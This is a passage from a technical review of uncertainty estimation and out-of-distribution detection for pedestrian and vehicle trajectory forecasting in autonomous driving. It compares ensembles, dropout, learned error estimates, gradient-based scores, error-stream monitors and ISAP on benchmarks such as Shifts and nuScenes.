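| One each of LAformer, LaPred and PGP | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| LAformer, trained three times | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| LAformer, three dropout runs | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| LAformer, one network | 0.26 | 0.26 | – |
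| LaPred, trained three times | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Again, total uncertainty was usually at least as good as epistemic uncertainty alone. Separately trained networks did better than dropout for all three architectures, although the gain was small for LAformer. An older score, the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods, had a correlation of at most 0.17.

Even the best correlation, 0.39, is modest, with the score accounting for about 15% of the variation in error. The error measure may be part of the reason, because the forecast at the corner has a high entropy and a minADE of zero. It can't be the whole explanation, because Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, measured the error of the average predicted path for vehicles on German motorways and found correlations of 0.34 with dropout and 0.33 with an ensemble. They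 split the variance of the positions instead of the entropy. The ensemble's five-second forecasts were more accurate, with an ADE of 0.44 metres against 0.54, but its uncertainty did not follow the errors any better.

### Training the score on the model's errors

The scores so far are by-products of prediction. Kose and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards uncertainty for matching error. During training, the software sorts each forecast into one of four groups, according to whether its error and its certainty are above or below set limits. The added loss is

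$$L = -\ln\frac{n_{\text{accurate, certain}} + n_{\text{inaccurate, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

The loss is 0.36 if seven forecasts in ten fall into the two desired groups and 0 if all ten do. A simple count would give no direction for adjusting the network, so the method replaces each count with a sum that varies smoothly with error and certainty.

On vehicles in the Shifts data set, the loss raised the correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.48 to 0.57 for a network that learned to imitate recorded driving, and raised the AUROC for detecting inaccurate forecasts from 0.76 to 0.81. It also reduced the area under the retention curve, where lower is better, from 0.416 to 0.330, compared with 0.384 for an ordinary ensemble of three. The ensemble's forecasts were slightly more accurate, so the network's smaller area came from ranking its forecasts better by uncertainty.

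The loss can also make the forecasts less accurate. In its plain form, it increased the network's average error from 1.48 to 1.88 metres. Forecasts that are both inaccurate and uncertain count as successes, so a network can lower the loss without becoming more accurate. Kose and colleagues prevented this by giving three times the weight to forecasts that are both accurate and certain, which reduced the error to 1.46 metres.

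Another approach estimates uncertainty without changing the predictor. In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) train the trajectory network, freeze it, and then train a small second network to estimate how far off each predicted position will be. The second network uses the predicted path and the first network's internal description of the traffic. The table compares the method's improvement score on SinD with those of other methods and lists the combined time for prediction and scoring.

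| Uncertainty score | Improvement score (ADE) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Highest manoeuvre probability | 0.70 | 24 ms |
| Spread across manoeuvres | 0.77 | 24 ms |
| Error in reconstructing the input | 0.83 | 11 ms |
| Dropout, five runs | 0.87 | 37 ms |
| Five-member ensemble | 0.89 | 37 ms |
| Learned error estimate | 0.92 | 11 ms |

The learned estimate was best and took less than a third of the ensemble's time. Their average errors along the cut-off curve were close, at 0.061 metres for the learned estimate and 0.062 metres for the ensemble, probably because the ensemble's forecasts were more accurate before any were rejected.

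The method may underestimate rare errors. The printed loss is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual error, which is minimised by estimating the median error. If the predictor outputs only "straight on" at the corner and three people in ten turn, the forecast is nearly right for seven and 5.9 metres off for three. The second network would then minimise its loss by estimating a small error for all ten. A squared loss would lead it to estimate the average, about 1.8 metres. The first network also outputs only one path, and Shao, Li and Wang leave forecasts with several paths to future work.

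### Uncertainty and failures in simulated driving

Uncertainty can also predict failures of the software that controls the car. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network in simulation, where copies of it controlled all the road users. Their uncertainty score added the mutual information of the chosen actions over five dropout runs to the spread in the network's estimates of how well the drive would go.

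Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated drives by this score. In the lowest tenth, 1.0% ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish, compared with 15.0% in the highest tenth. Given the network's overall failure rates, the highest tenth probably contained at least 40% of all failures. However, 85% of the drives in that tenth succeeded, so a car that stopped for every such case would usually stop unnecessarily. They did not compare mutual information with total entropy, so the experiment does not contradict the results on manoeuvres. The scores concern the network's own driving, not its forecasts of pedestrians.

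### Tests on pedestrians

Evidence for pedestrian trajectories is limited. The most direct measurement comes from Shao, Li and Wang, who report their learned estimate separately for each type of road user in SinD. Its improvement score was 0.80 for pedestrians, 0.88 for people on bicycles and motorcycles, and 0.92 for small vehicles. They attribute the difference to pedestrians' less regular movement and frequent traffic violations. They do not give pedestrian scores for the ensemble or dropout, so either could work better for pedestrians. All the pedestrian data came from drone footage of one intersection, which also supplied the training data.

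Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Long-Term On-Board Prediction of People in Traffic Scenes under Uncertainty*, ran the earliest test from a moving car. They predicted the bounding boxes of pedestrians and cyclists one second ahead in short inner-city dashcam videos. They ran the network 50 times with dropout, then added the variance between runs to the noise the network predicted. Their plots show larger errors where the uncertainty was higher. They also call the uncertainty an upper bound on the error, but the bound is only the largest error they observed at each uncertainty level. They report no rejection curve or AUROC.

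Much of the uncertainty came from not knowing how the car would move. When the network received the car's true future speed and steering, its mean squared error fell from 618 to 343 square pixels. Giving the network the car's planned path could therefore reduce uncertainty about where the pedestrian will appear in the image.

Later pedestrian studies mostly examine accuracy, calibration or planning. *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation* (2022) found that the average path over dropout runs was more accurate than a single prediction, but the true path sometimes fell outside the predicted spread. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) used an ensemble's uncertainty to limit where a planner could send a robot.

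Hetzel and colleagues write that studies of human trajectories rarely check whether uncertainty is reliable. Their model, tested on four pedestrian trajectory datasets, predicts areas that should contain the pedestrian with a stated probability. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) also aims for reliable uncertainty, using a different training method. But, as with crossing probabilities, good calibration does not show that a score can identify bad forecasts.

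Tracking errors add uncertainty that many forecasts leave out. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) treats each past position as a bell curve instead of an exact point and carries that uncertainty into the forecast. If a pedestrian is half hidden by parked cars, her bounding box may jump from frame to frame. An uncertainty score that treats her track as exact can then be low even though her position is very uncertain.

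## Recognising traffic scenes unlike the training data

Shao and colleagues' uncertainty scores were less reliable at an American intersection that was not in their training data. A self-driving car in a new city has this problem on every street, so several groups have built detectors for unfamiliar traffic scenes. Most of the comparable results come from the vehicle part of the Shifts benchmark, which contains no pedestrian forecasts.

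### Trained in dry Moscow, tested in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

Yandex's self-driving cars recorded 600,000 scenes in six places in Russia, Israel and the United States. The model receives a detailed map and the first five seconds of each ten-second scene, then forecasts a vehicle's position at 25 moments over the next five seconds. The input includes pedestrians' positions and velocities, but the model does not forecast their paths. The scenes are harder to predict than average traffic because Yandex included extra ones in which its own prediction system had made mistakes.

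Malinin and colleagues trained their models on 388,406 scenes from Moscow, all without rain or snow. Their final test set has 26,865 more such scenes and 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in rain, sleet or snow. Because the test set has no scenes of Moscow in bad weather, the overall result does not show whether a detector that picks out the Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor scenes is responding to the weather, the road layout or the way people drive there.

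### How an ensemble rates a path

The benchmark's baselines use Robust Imitative Planning, a method for choosing a self-driving car's own path. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which trains several networks to imitate expert drivers. Each network can then rate any path by the logarithm of how likely an expert would be to drive it. The table shows made-up ratings from three networks whose training data included no roundabouts.

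| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Left, against the traffic | −9 | −1 | −8 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Around the ring | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 0.7 |

Network 1 alone would drive across the island, and network 2 alone would drive against the traffic. Robust Imitative Planning picks the path with the best average rating or, in a more cautious version, the one whose lowest rating is best. Both rules choose the ring. Filos and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the ratings:

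$$u(\mathbf y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(\mathbf y \mid \mathbf x)\big]$$

Here $q_k(\mathbf y \mid \mathbf x)$ is the likelihood that network $k$ assigns to path $\mathbf y$ in scene $\mathbf x$.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* trained networks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on road types that the town lacked. At roundabouts, a cautious rule that chose the plan with the best worst-case score across several networks completed 42% of drives without an infraction, compared with 20% for a single network. The paper also examined the uncertainty four seconds before each of 50 crashes per method. The variance between the networks' scores was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not.

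Malinin and colleagues adapted the method to forecasting other vehicles. Five networks propose ten paths each, and every network rates all 50. The software averages the five ratings of each path and keeps the five highest-rated paths. It then averages the ratings of those five and reverses the sign to get one uncertainty score for the forecast.

This score does not measure how much the networks disagree. In the table, the path across the island has an average of −6, but a path that all three networks rated −6 would have the same average. Malinin and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the ratings from their average, so that disagreement lowers the score. On the two tests described next, this version did slightly worse than the plain average for one of their two kinds of network and slightly better for the other.

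### Ranking errors and recognising new cities

The benchmark's main error measure is the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL). For a forecast with a single path, it is half the sum of the squared distances, in metres, between predicted and true positions. A miss that grows steadily to two metres after five seconds scores about 18, and one that grows to four metres scores about 71, so large misses dominate the average. With several paths, the error stays low if the forecast gives a reasonable probability to the path the vehicle took.

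Malinin and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, which uses a simple recurrent network to predict one position after another, with the deep imitative model, whose more flexible decoder produced more varied paths. The next table shows the results for ensembles of five. The random rejection column is calculated as half the overall error, because replacing forecasts with the truth in random order lowers the error linearly to zero.

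| | Behaviour cloning | Deep imitative model |
|---|---|---|
| cNLL, Moscow | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| cNLL, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | 95.0 | 78.9 |
| cNLL, all test scenes | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| Area under the retention curve | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| Area with random rejection | 32.6 | 28.4 |
| AUROC for detecting shifted scenes | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Behaviour cloning had a larger error than the deep imitative model but a smaller retention area, so its uncertainty score ranked its own errors better. Its area was a third of what random rejection would give, compared with about half for the deep imitative model. The accuracy ranking depended on the error measure, as behaviour cloning had the lower average distance error when each path was weighted by its probability, at 1.08 metres against 1.49.

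Neither score could reliably distinguish scenes in a new city from familiar ones. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above chance, for both single networks and ensembles of five. Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty may be high in all the scenes. For example, a driver approaching a T-junction may turn either way in both Moscow and Ann Arbor, so a score that rises at every junction does little to distinguish the two cities.

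### The 2021 challenge

Yandex used the Shifts dataset for a public competition in 2021. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the entry that came second. The baselines took an overhead image of each scene as input. This entry instead used a graph of lanes, crosswalks and past tracks, which a transformer turned into several possible paths.

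To estimate uncertainty, Pustynnikov and Eremeev replaced the ensemble with a single network that ends in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows as inputs get further from the training data. A constraint called spectral normalisation is meant to stop the network from giving different scenes the same internal description.

Trained on half the data, the model reached a cNLL of 15.6 and a retention area of 2.62, about a quarter of the best baseline's area in the table. Most of that gain came from better forecasts. Random rejection would have given the model an area of 7.8, so the uncertainty score cut the area to about a third of that, as it did for behaviour cloning. The AUROC for detecting shifted scenes was 0.54.

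### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of new cities would reduce the average error only slightly. In the behaviour-cloning results, shifted scenes account for about a fifth of all forecasts, judging by how the averages combine. Withholding them all would lower the average weighted distance error only from 1.08 to 1.03 metres. The cNLL, which gives large misses more weight, would fall by 11%. Most forecasts in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor are about as good as those in Moscow, and many of the bad forecasts are from Moscow.

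*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds two separate scores on top of one forecasting network. The first comes from a mixture of six bell curves fitted to the network's internal descriptions of the training scenes, and it is high for scenes that are improbable under that mixture. The second comes from a small network trained to estimate the forecast's error, much like the learned estimate of Shao, Li and Wang. The table compares both with other scores for the same forecasts. The retention area here uses the weighted distance error.

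| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Retention area |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Average path confidence | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Gaussian process variance | 0.526 | 0.265 |
| Learned error estimate | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Likelihood under the predicted spread | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Random rejection | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| Ranking by true error | – | 0.190 |

The mixture detected shifted scenes best but ranked errors poorly. The learned error estimate ranked errors almost perfectly but hardly detected scenes from a new city. A car that needs both kinds of warning would have to compute both scores, which added 0.14 milliseconds per forecast in this experiment.

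Scenes can also be unfamiliar in several ways. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) split about 45,000 Waymo scenes into training and test sets in three ways, each keeping one kind of scene out of training, and tested four established forecasting networks and a simple baseline. The average error of the best predicted path was 24% higher on the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, with those users deleted. It was about 13% higher on unusual road layouts and 14% higher on scenes with the most potential for conflict. With an ordinary random split, the difference was below 1%.

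The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads. Forecasts there were less accurate, but the predicted paths came too close to other road users 5% less often. In the scenes with potential conflicts, the paths came too close 26% more often, although distance error rose by almost the same amount. The danger of an error therefore can't be judged from its size or from how unfamiliar the scene is. Navarro and colleagues add that the field still has no standard way to compare robustness across such shifts.

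### Forecasting the past

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, report the highest AUROC for the Shifts test scenes among these methods. A forecasting loss might reveal an unfamiliar scene, but the car can't compute the loss until it knows where the vehicle went. Their method avoids the wait by forecasting something that has already happened:

1. Take a trained forecasting network and freeze its encoder, the part that turns a scene into an internal description.
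2. Split the observed track in half. On Shifts, this gives 12 positions and then 13.
3. Train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the first. The original forecasts do not change, because they do not use this decoder.
4. In the car, forecast the second half of each new track and compute the loss against the positions that the car observed.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the numbers entering the decoder's last layer. The length of the gradient is the score.

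The gradient shows how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the track better. A simplified case shows why it can carry information that the loss lacks. Suppose a decoder predicts one coordinate with a bell curve of spread $\sigma$ and misses by $e$. Apart from a constant, the loss is $e^2/2\sigma^2 + \ln\sigma$, and the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$. A miss of 1 metre with a spread of 1 metre has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. A miss of 0.5 metres with a spread of 0.25 metres has a loss of 0.6 and a gradient of 8. The losses are almost equal, but the gradient is eight times larger for the second forecast, whose spread was far too small for its error.

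On the Shifts dataset, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for Wiederer and colleagues' mixture method, 0.59 for a variant of that method with a fixed spread, and 0.51 for the loss alone. The gradient score's result depends heavily on where the gradient is measured. Its AUROC was only 0.60 at the encoder's output and 0.59 over all the parameters.

De Vita and colleagues also removed some manoeuvres from the Argoverse training data and treated them as unfamiliar in testing. The AUROC was 0.71 for right turns, 0.70 for left turns and 0.79 for fast driving, defined as a top speed above the median. These figures are less reliable than the one for Shifts because the results varied between runs and the unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method relies on. In those cases, a car that raised an alarm for large gradients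 would flag the wrong tracks. De Vita and colleagues attribute these problems to unstable training after the removal of so much data.

They also tested the score as a crash warning in a simple highway simulator. They trained the decoder on 10,000 drives without collisions, then scored 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 drives that ended in a crash, the latter one second before impact. The AUROC was 0.96 at both intersections and roundabouts. Isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, reached 0.68 at intersections and 0.91 at roundabouts. Computing the score took three to four milliseconds, which is fast enough for use in a car.

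### False alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare

The number of false alarms at an AUROC of 0.71 depends on the threshold and on how the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes are distributed. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, their centres are 0.78 standard deviations apart. The table applies this separation to 10,000 forecasts, 100 of them for unfamiliar scenes.

| Unfamiliar scenes detected | Familiar scenes flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms |
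|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52% | 80 | 5,180 |
| 50% | 22% | 50 | 2,150 |
| 19% | 5% | 19 | 495 |
| 6% | 1% | 6 | 99 |

A threshold that caught 80 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes would also flag more than half of ordinary traffic, and only about 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. A planner that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly most of the time. Even the strictest threshold in the table produces about 16 false alarms for each correct one.

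Such a detector would be less useful on the road than the Shifts test suggests, because about a fifth of the test's forecasts are from new cities. With that mix, about 28% of alarms would be correct at the threshold in the top row. Even an excellent detector has trouble where unfamiliar scenes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 scenes were unfamiliar, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would still raise about 70 false alarms while catching 80 of them.

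### Waiting for the errors

Collecting evidence over time can reduce false alarms. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) treats the move into unfamiliar traffic as a change in the stream of prediction errors, which the car records by comparing each forecast of another vehicle's path with where that vehicle goes. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) reports that errors alternate between a low and a high mode even in familiar traffic, and adjusts the alarm threshold to the current mode.

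The latest version, which Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe, compares each block of 50 errors with the pattern of errors in the training data. It looks at pairs of consecutive errors, so it can respond to a change in how often the errors switch between modes. The software keeps a running total:

$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}$$

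$D_k$ is the distance between block $k$ and the training pattern, and $\zeta$ is the typical distance in familiar traffic, which Guo and Su set at 0.05. The alarm sounds when the running total $W_k$ exceeds a threshold. If the distance rises to 0.25, each block adds 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, and the total passes a threshold of 0.5 at the third block. If only one block is unusual, the total rises by 0.2 and then tends to fall as normal traffic resumes. Guo and Su prove that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while their upper limit on the detection delay grows only linearly.

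The AUROC was 0.93 on American highways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense traffic in Beijing. At a threshold that detects 95% of the shifts, the method wrongly flagged 24% to 39% of familiar cases, compared with 57% to 78% for two scores computed separately for each moment.

Guo and Su, however, created their shifts artificially by moving the observed positions about half a metre on average, which raised the average error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. A detector that monitors errors should detect an increase that large. The real change of city, from Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, raised the weighted distance error by only about a quarter for behaviour cloning and a fifth for Wiederer and colleagues' network.

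The method is also inherently slow. At ten forecasts a second, it takes five seconds to collect a block of 50 errors, and the car can't compute any of them until it has observed the true positions. The method could detect that the car has entered a district where its forecasts are unreliable, but it could not show in time whether a forecast for a particular pedestrian at the kerb is reliable.

### Detectors for pedestrians

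One detector that did use pedestrian tracks, from *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), applies an ensemble-based score to Trajectron++ forecasts on nuScenes. The test set had 6,230 ordinary pedestrian tracks and 230 with altered behaviour, which the paper describes as insurance fraud. The threshold came from 100 calibration cases.

Many moments in the altered tracks looked normal, so the detector flagged a whole track if any moment exceeded the threshold. This caught far more of the altered tracks but also flagged more ordinary ones. For example, a threshold that wrongly flags 4% of moments would wrongly flag about a third of ten-moment tracks if the moments were independent. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 4%.

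De Vita and colleagues report no pedestrian results for the gradient score, and pedestrians would be a harder case for it. On Shifts, it had five seconds of past movement to split in half. A person who steps out from behind a parked van may have been visible for less than one second. Someone waiting at the kerb has a track that barely moves, so its second half is easy to forecast whether or not the scene resembles the training data.

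## Splitting uncertainty into behaviour, road structure and social context

A single score for unfamiliarity doesn't show what caused it. A vehicle may be moving strangely, the junction may have an unusual layout, or the surrounding traffic may be unlike anything in the training data, and an engineer would need to collect different recordings in each case. TrEP's score for the child crossing with an adult didn't show the cause either.

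Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, designed Interpretable Self-Aware Prediction (ISAP), a trajectory forecasting method whose network divides epistemic uncertainty among three sources: a road user's past behaviour, the road structure and the social context (other road users nearby). They tested it only on vehicles.

### Evidence from similar training cases

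ISAP computes evidence by a method that Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) introduced in *Posterior Network*. TrEP's last layer outputs evidence directly, and nothing forces that output towards zero for an unfamiliar pedestrian. A Posterior Network derives the evidence from how common similar cases were in training. An encoder condenses each input into a short list of numbers, the code $\mathbf z$. For each class $c$, a density model learns how the codes of the training cases are distributed. The evidence $\beta_c$ is the density at the new code multiplied by the number of training cases in the class, $N_c$:

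$$\beta_c = N_c \cdot P(\mathbf z \mid c), \qquad \alpha_c = 1 + \beta_c$$

The values of $\alpha$ define a Dirichlet distribution, as in TrEP. A density must integrate to 1 over all possible codes, so a model that assigns a high density near the training cases can assign little elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues call $N_c$ a certainty budget.

The scooter rider from earlier, to whom a simple network gave a crossing probability of 0.998, shows the difference. Suppose the code is now the speed towards the road. The training data contain 300 crossers with an average speed of 1.5 metres per second and 300 non-crossers with an average of 0.2, and the speeds in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4.

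| Speed towards the road | Evidence for crossing | Evidence for not crossing | Probability of crossing | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 299 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 m/s | 80 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4.5 m/s (scooter) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model assigns no evidence to the scooter rider, so the probability returns to 0.5 and the uncertainty is at its maximum. At 0.85 metres per second the probability is also 0.5, but the uncertainty is low because many training pedestrians of both kinds moved at about that speed. TrEP's loss discourages this combination of a 0.5 probability and low uncertainty, whereas a Posterior Network can represent it.

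Real codes rarely follow a bell curve, so Posterior Networks use normalizing flows, which bend a bell curve into a more complicated shape through a chain of reversible steps while keeping the total probability at 1. When Charpentier and colleagues removed the flows, accuracy on a set of motor measurements fell from 98% to 55%, and the score for detecting classes left out of training fell from 0.89 to 0.31.

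The encoder is a weak point because it can turn very different inputs into the same code, as a reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, pointed out. If a scooter rider and a jogger share a code, the density model will treat the rider as familiar.

### Three codes for one scene

ISAP extends CoverNet, a network that chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths instead of drawing new ones. Itkina and Kochenderfer used 64 candidates, each covering the next six seconds. The correct class for a training case is the candidate closest to the path that the vehicle took. The method works as follows:

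1. Draw the scene from above as an image that shows the road map, the vehicle's recent path and the recent paths of other road users.
2. Run the image through a network with three branches. Each branch also receives the vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turning, and outputs a code of four numbers. One code is for behaviour, one for the road and one for the other road users.
3. During training, make each branch rebuild its own part of the input. The behaviour branch rebuilds the vehicle's past path and motion, and the other two rebuild an image of the map and an image of the other road users.
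4. Compute how common each code was in training for each of the 64 candidate paths. This takes 64 normalizing flows per branch, or 192 in all.
5. Multiply each density by the class count to get the evidence, then average the three sets.

For a source $s$ (behaviour, road or social context) and a candidate path $c$, the formulas are

$$\alpha_{s,c} = 1 + N_c \cdot r(\mathbf z_s \mid c), \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{\alpha_{\text{behaviour},c} + \alpha_{\text{road},c} + \alpha_{\text{social},c}}{3}$$

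where $r$ is the density. The probability of a path is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and $\alpha_0$, the sum of $\alpha_c$ over all 64 paths, measures how familiar the scene is. With no evidence at all, each path keeps its starting value of 1, so $\alpha_0$ is 64. A higher total means lower epistemic uncertainty. Each source also has its own total, which ranges upwards from 64 in the same way.

The totals are not counts of similar vehicles. Itkina and Kochenderfer set the sum of all $N_c$ to $e^6$, about 403, although one of their training sets had 25,669 cases. The evidence can still run into thousands, because a density can exceed 1 where codes lie close together. If the codes for one path form a four-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, the density at its centre is 253. Doubling the standard deviation cuts it to 16. An $\alpha_0$ of 3,000 can therefore be interpreted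 only by comparing it with other totals from the same source.

### What the training rewards

The loss adds the three rebuilding errors to a term for the forecast:

$$L = \underbrace{-\mathbb E\big[\ln p_d\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(D(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,D(\mathbf 1)\big)}_{\text{forecast}} + \lambda_{\text{behaviour}} L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_{\text{road}} L_{\text{road}} + \lambda_{\text{social}} L_{\text{social}}$$

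Here $p_d$ is the probability of the correct path $d$, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. The first term decreases as the evidence increases, even if the probabilities stay the same. With two classes at a probability of 0.5 each, it is 1.00 when both values of $\alpha$ are 1 and 0.70 when both are 100. The KL term counteracts this by favouring the flat distribution, but Itkina and Kochenderfer multiplied it by only 0.00001. The density models must therefore do almost all of the limiting of evidence in unfamiliar scenes.

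In one of the two tests, they also gave the social rebuilding error ten times the weight of the other errors. Other road users cover very little of the image, and without the extra weight the network learned to rebuild an empty road.

### Fast vehicles and Boston roundabouts

Itkina and Kochenderfer ran two tests on nuScenes. In the first, the training data contained only vehicles that had moved less than 10 metres in the observed second, an average speed below 36 km/h, and faster vehicles counted as unfamiliar. In the second, the training data came from two Singapore neighbourhoods and excluded scenes that nuScenes describes as having a roundabout or a big street. The unfamiliar cases were Boston scenes described as having a roundabout.

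The table shows the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar cases. For ISAP and Post-CoverNet, a version of ISAP with one code instead of three, the "uncertainty score" is the total evidence. For the ensembles, it is the variance of the members' probabilities.

| Method | Fast vehicles: uncertainty score | Fast vehicles: highest probability | Boston: uncertainty score | Boston: highest probability |
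|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | – | 0.241 | – | 0.690 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.693 | 0.218 | 0.552 | 0.786 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.913 | 0.240 | 0.553 | 0.777 |
| Post-CoverNet | 0.919 | 0.652 | 0.756 | 0.724 |
| ISAP | 0.955 | 0.871 | 0.838 | 0.806 |

ISAP detected both kinds of unfamiliar case best. CoverNet's plain probability failed on fast vehicles in the way the scooter example suggests. In about three out of four pairs, the network assigned higher confidence to the fast vehicle than to the familiar one.

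ISAP's lead over ensembles on the Boston test shrinks if the ensembles are scored by their highest probability instead of their uncertainty, which an engineer with an ensemble could do. ISAP scored 0.838 and the ten-member ensemble's uncertainty scored 0.553, but the highest probability scored 0.777 with ten members and 0.786 with five.

Variance is also a poor summary of an ensemble's disagreement. In a Dirichlet distribution with a total of $\alpha_0$, the variance of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)/(\alpha_0+1)$, so it depends on $p$ as well as on the evidence. Another reviewer for NeurIPS suggested dividing $p(1-p)$ by the variance, which would give a fairer equivalent of total evidence. The variance results may also contain a mistake. For error detection on the 3,267 fast vehicles, the ensembles' AUROC and average precision were 0.648 and 0.001 with five members, and 0.991 and 0.034 with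 ten. Both pairs match what the formulas would give if only one of the 3,267 predictions had been right, but the results for highest probability suggest that the same ensembles were right about a fifth of the time.

The test on fast vehicles is also easy because it defines unfamiliar vehicles by the distance they moved, so a rule that measured that distance would have an AUROC of 1. The result shows that ISAP's evidence falls when one of its inputs leaves the training range, unlike the output of many networks. It doesn't show that ISAP would recognise unfamiliar behaviour that an engineer had not thought to measure.

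ISAP's advantage over Post-CoverNet may come from reconstructing its input, which Post-CoverNet did not have to do, rather than from splitting the code. Itkina and Kochenderfer think that simpler codes make the density easier to learn, but they also cite earlier findings that reconstruction improves estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Testing a version with a single code and a decoder would separate the two explanations.

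### Errors, accuracy and speed

ISAP was much weaker at finding wrong predictions. The next table gives the AUROC for error detection on familiar test cases.

| Score | Fast-vehicle test | Boston test |
|---|---|---|
| CoverNet, highest probability | 0.638 | 0.594 |
| Ensemble of ten, highest probability | 0.636 | 0.631 |
| ISAP, highest probability | 0.652 | 0.582 |
| ISAP, evidence for the chosen path | 0.621 | 0.575 |

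The evidence was slightly worse than ISAP's own probability in both tests, and on the Boston test it was also worse than the unmodified CoverNet's probability. A rejection rule that used the evidence would remove few errors in ordinary traffic. This may be partly because choosing the second-closest of the 64 paths counts as an error even when it is nearly as good as the closest.

The split also reduced accuracy somewhat. On the fast-vehicle test, the average error of the most likely path over six seconds rose from 4.33 metres for CoverNet to 4.71 for ISAP, and on the Boston test it rose from 4.73 to 4.82. The ten-member ensemble's errors on these tests were 4.25 and 4.23 metres, respectively. Some of ISAP's loss may be due to its image network, which was smaller than the others' to compensate for its extra parts.

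ISAP needs only one pass through the network, but its 192 density models make it slow. It took 1.25 seconds per forecast on a graphics card, compared with 0.22 for CoverNet and 1.09 for the five-member ensemble. A car would need a much faster version.

### A blind component in the average

Itkina and Kochenderfer used the average of the three sources' evidence to detect unfamiliar scenes. An average can hide a source that has no evidence. The totals in this table are made up.

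| Scene | Behaviour | Road | Social context | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything familiar | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Behaviour never seen in training | 64 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,021 | 64 |
| Everything slightly unusual | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

A rule that keeps forecasts with an average above 2,000 would keep the second scene and withhold the third, even though the second contains a vehicle whose behaviour is completely unfamiliar. Applying a threshold of 500 to the lowest of the three values would instead withhold the second scene and keep the third.

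The averaging also affects the forecast. Each source influences the probabilities in proportion to its evidence, so in the second scene the behaviour branch, with 64 of the 6,064 units, has about 1% of the influence. A low weight is reasonable for a branch with so little evidence, but the average total of 2,021 does not show that the forecast then depends almost entirely on the road and neighbouring traffic, for a vehicle moving in a way the training data did not cover.

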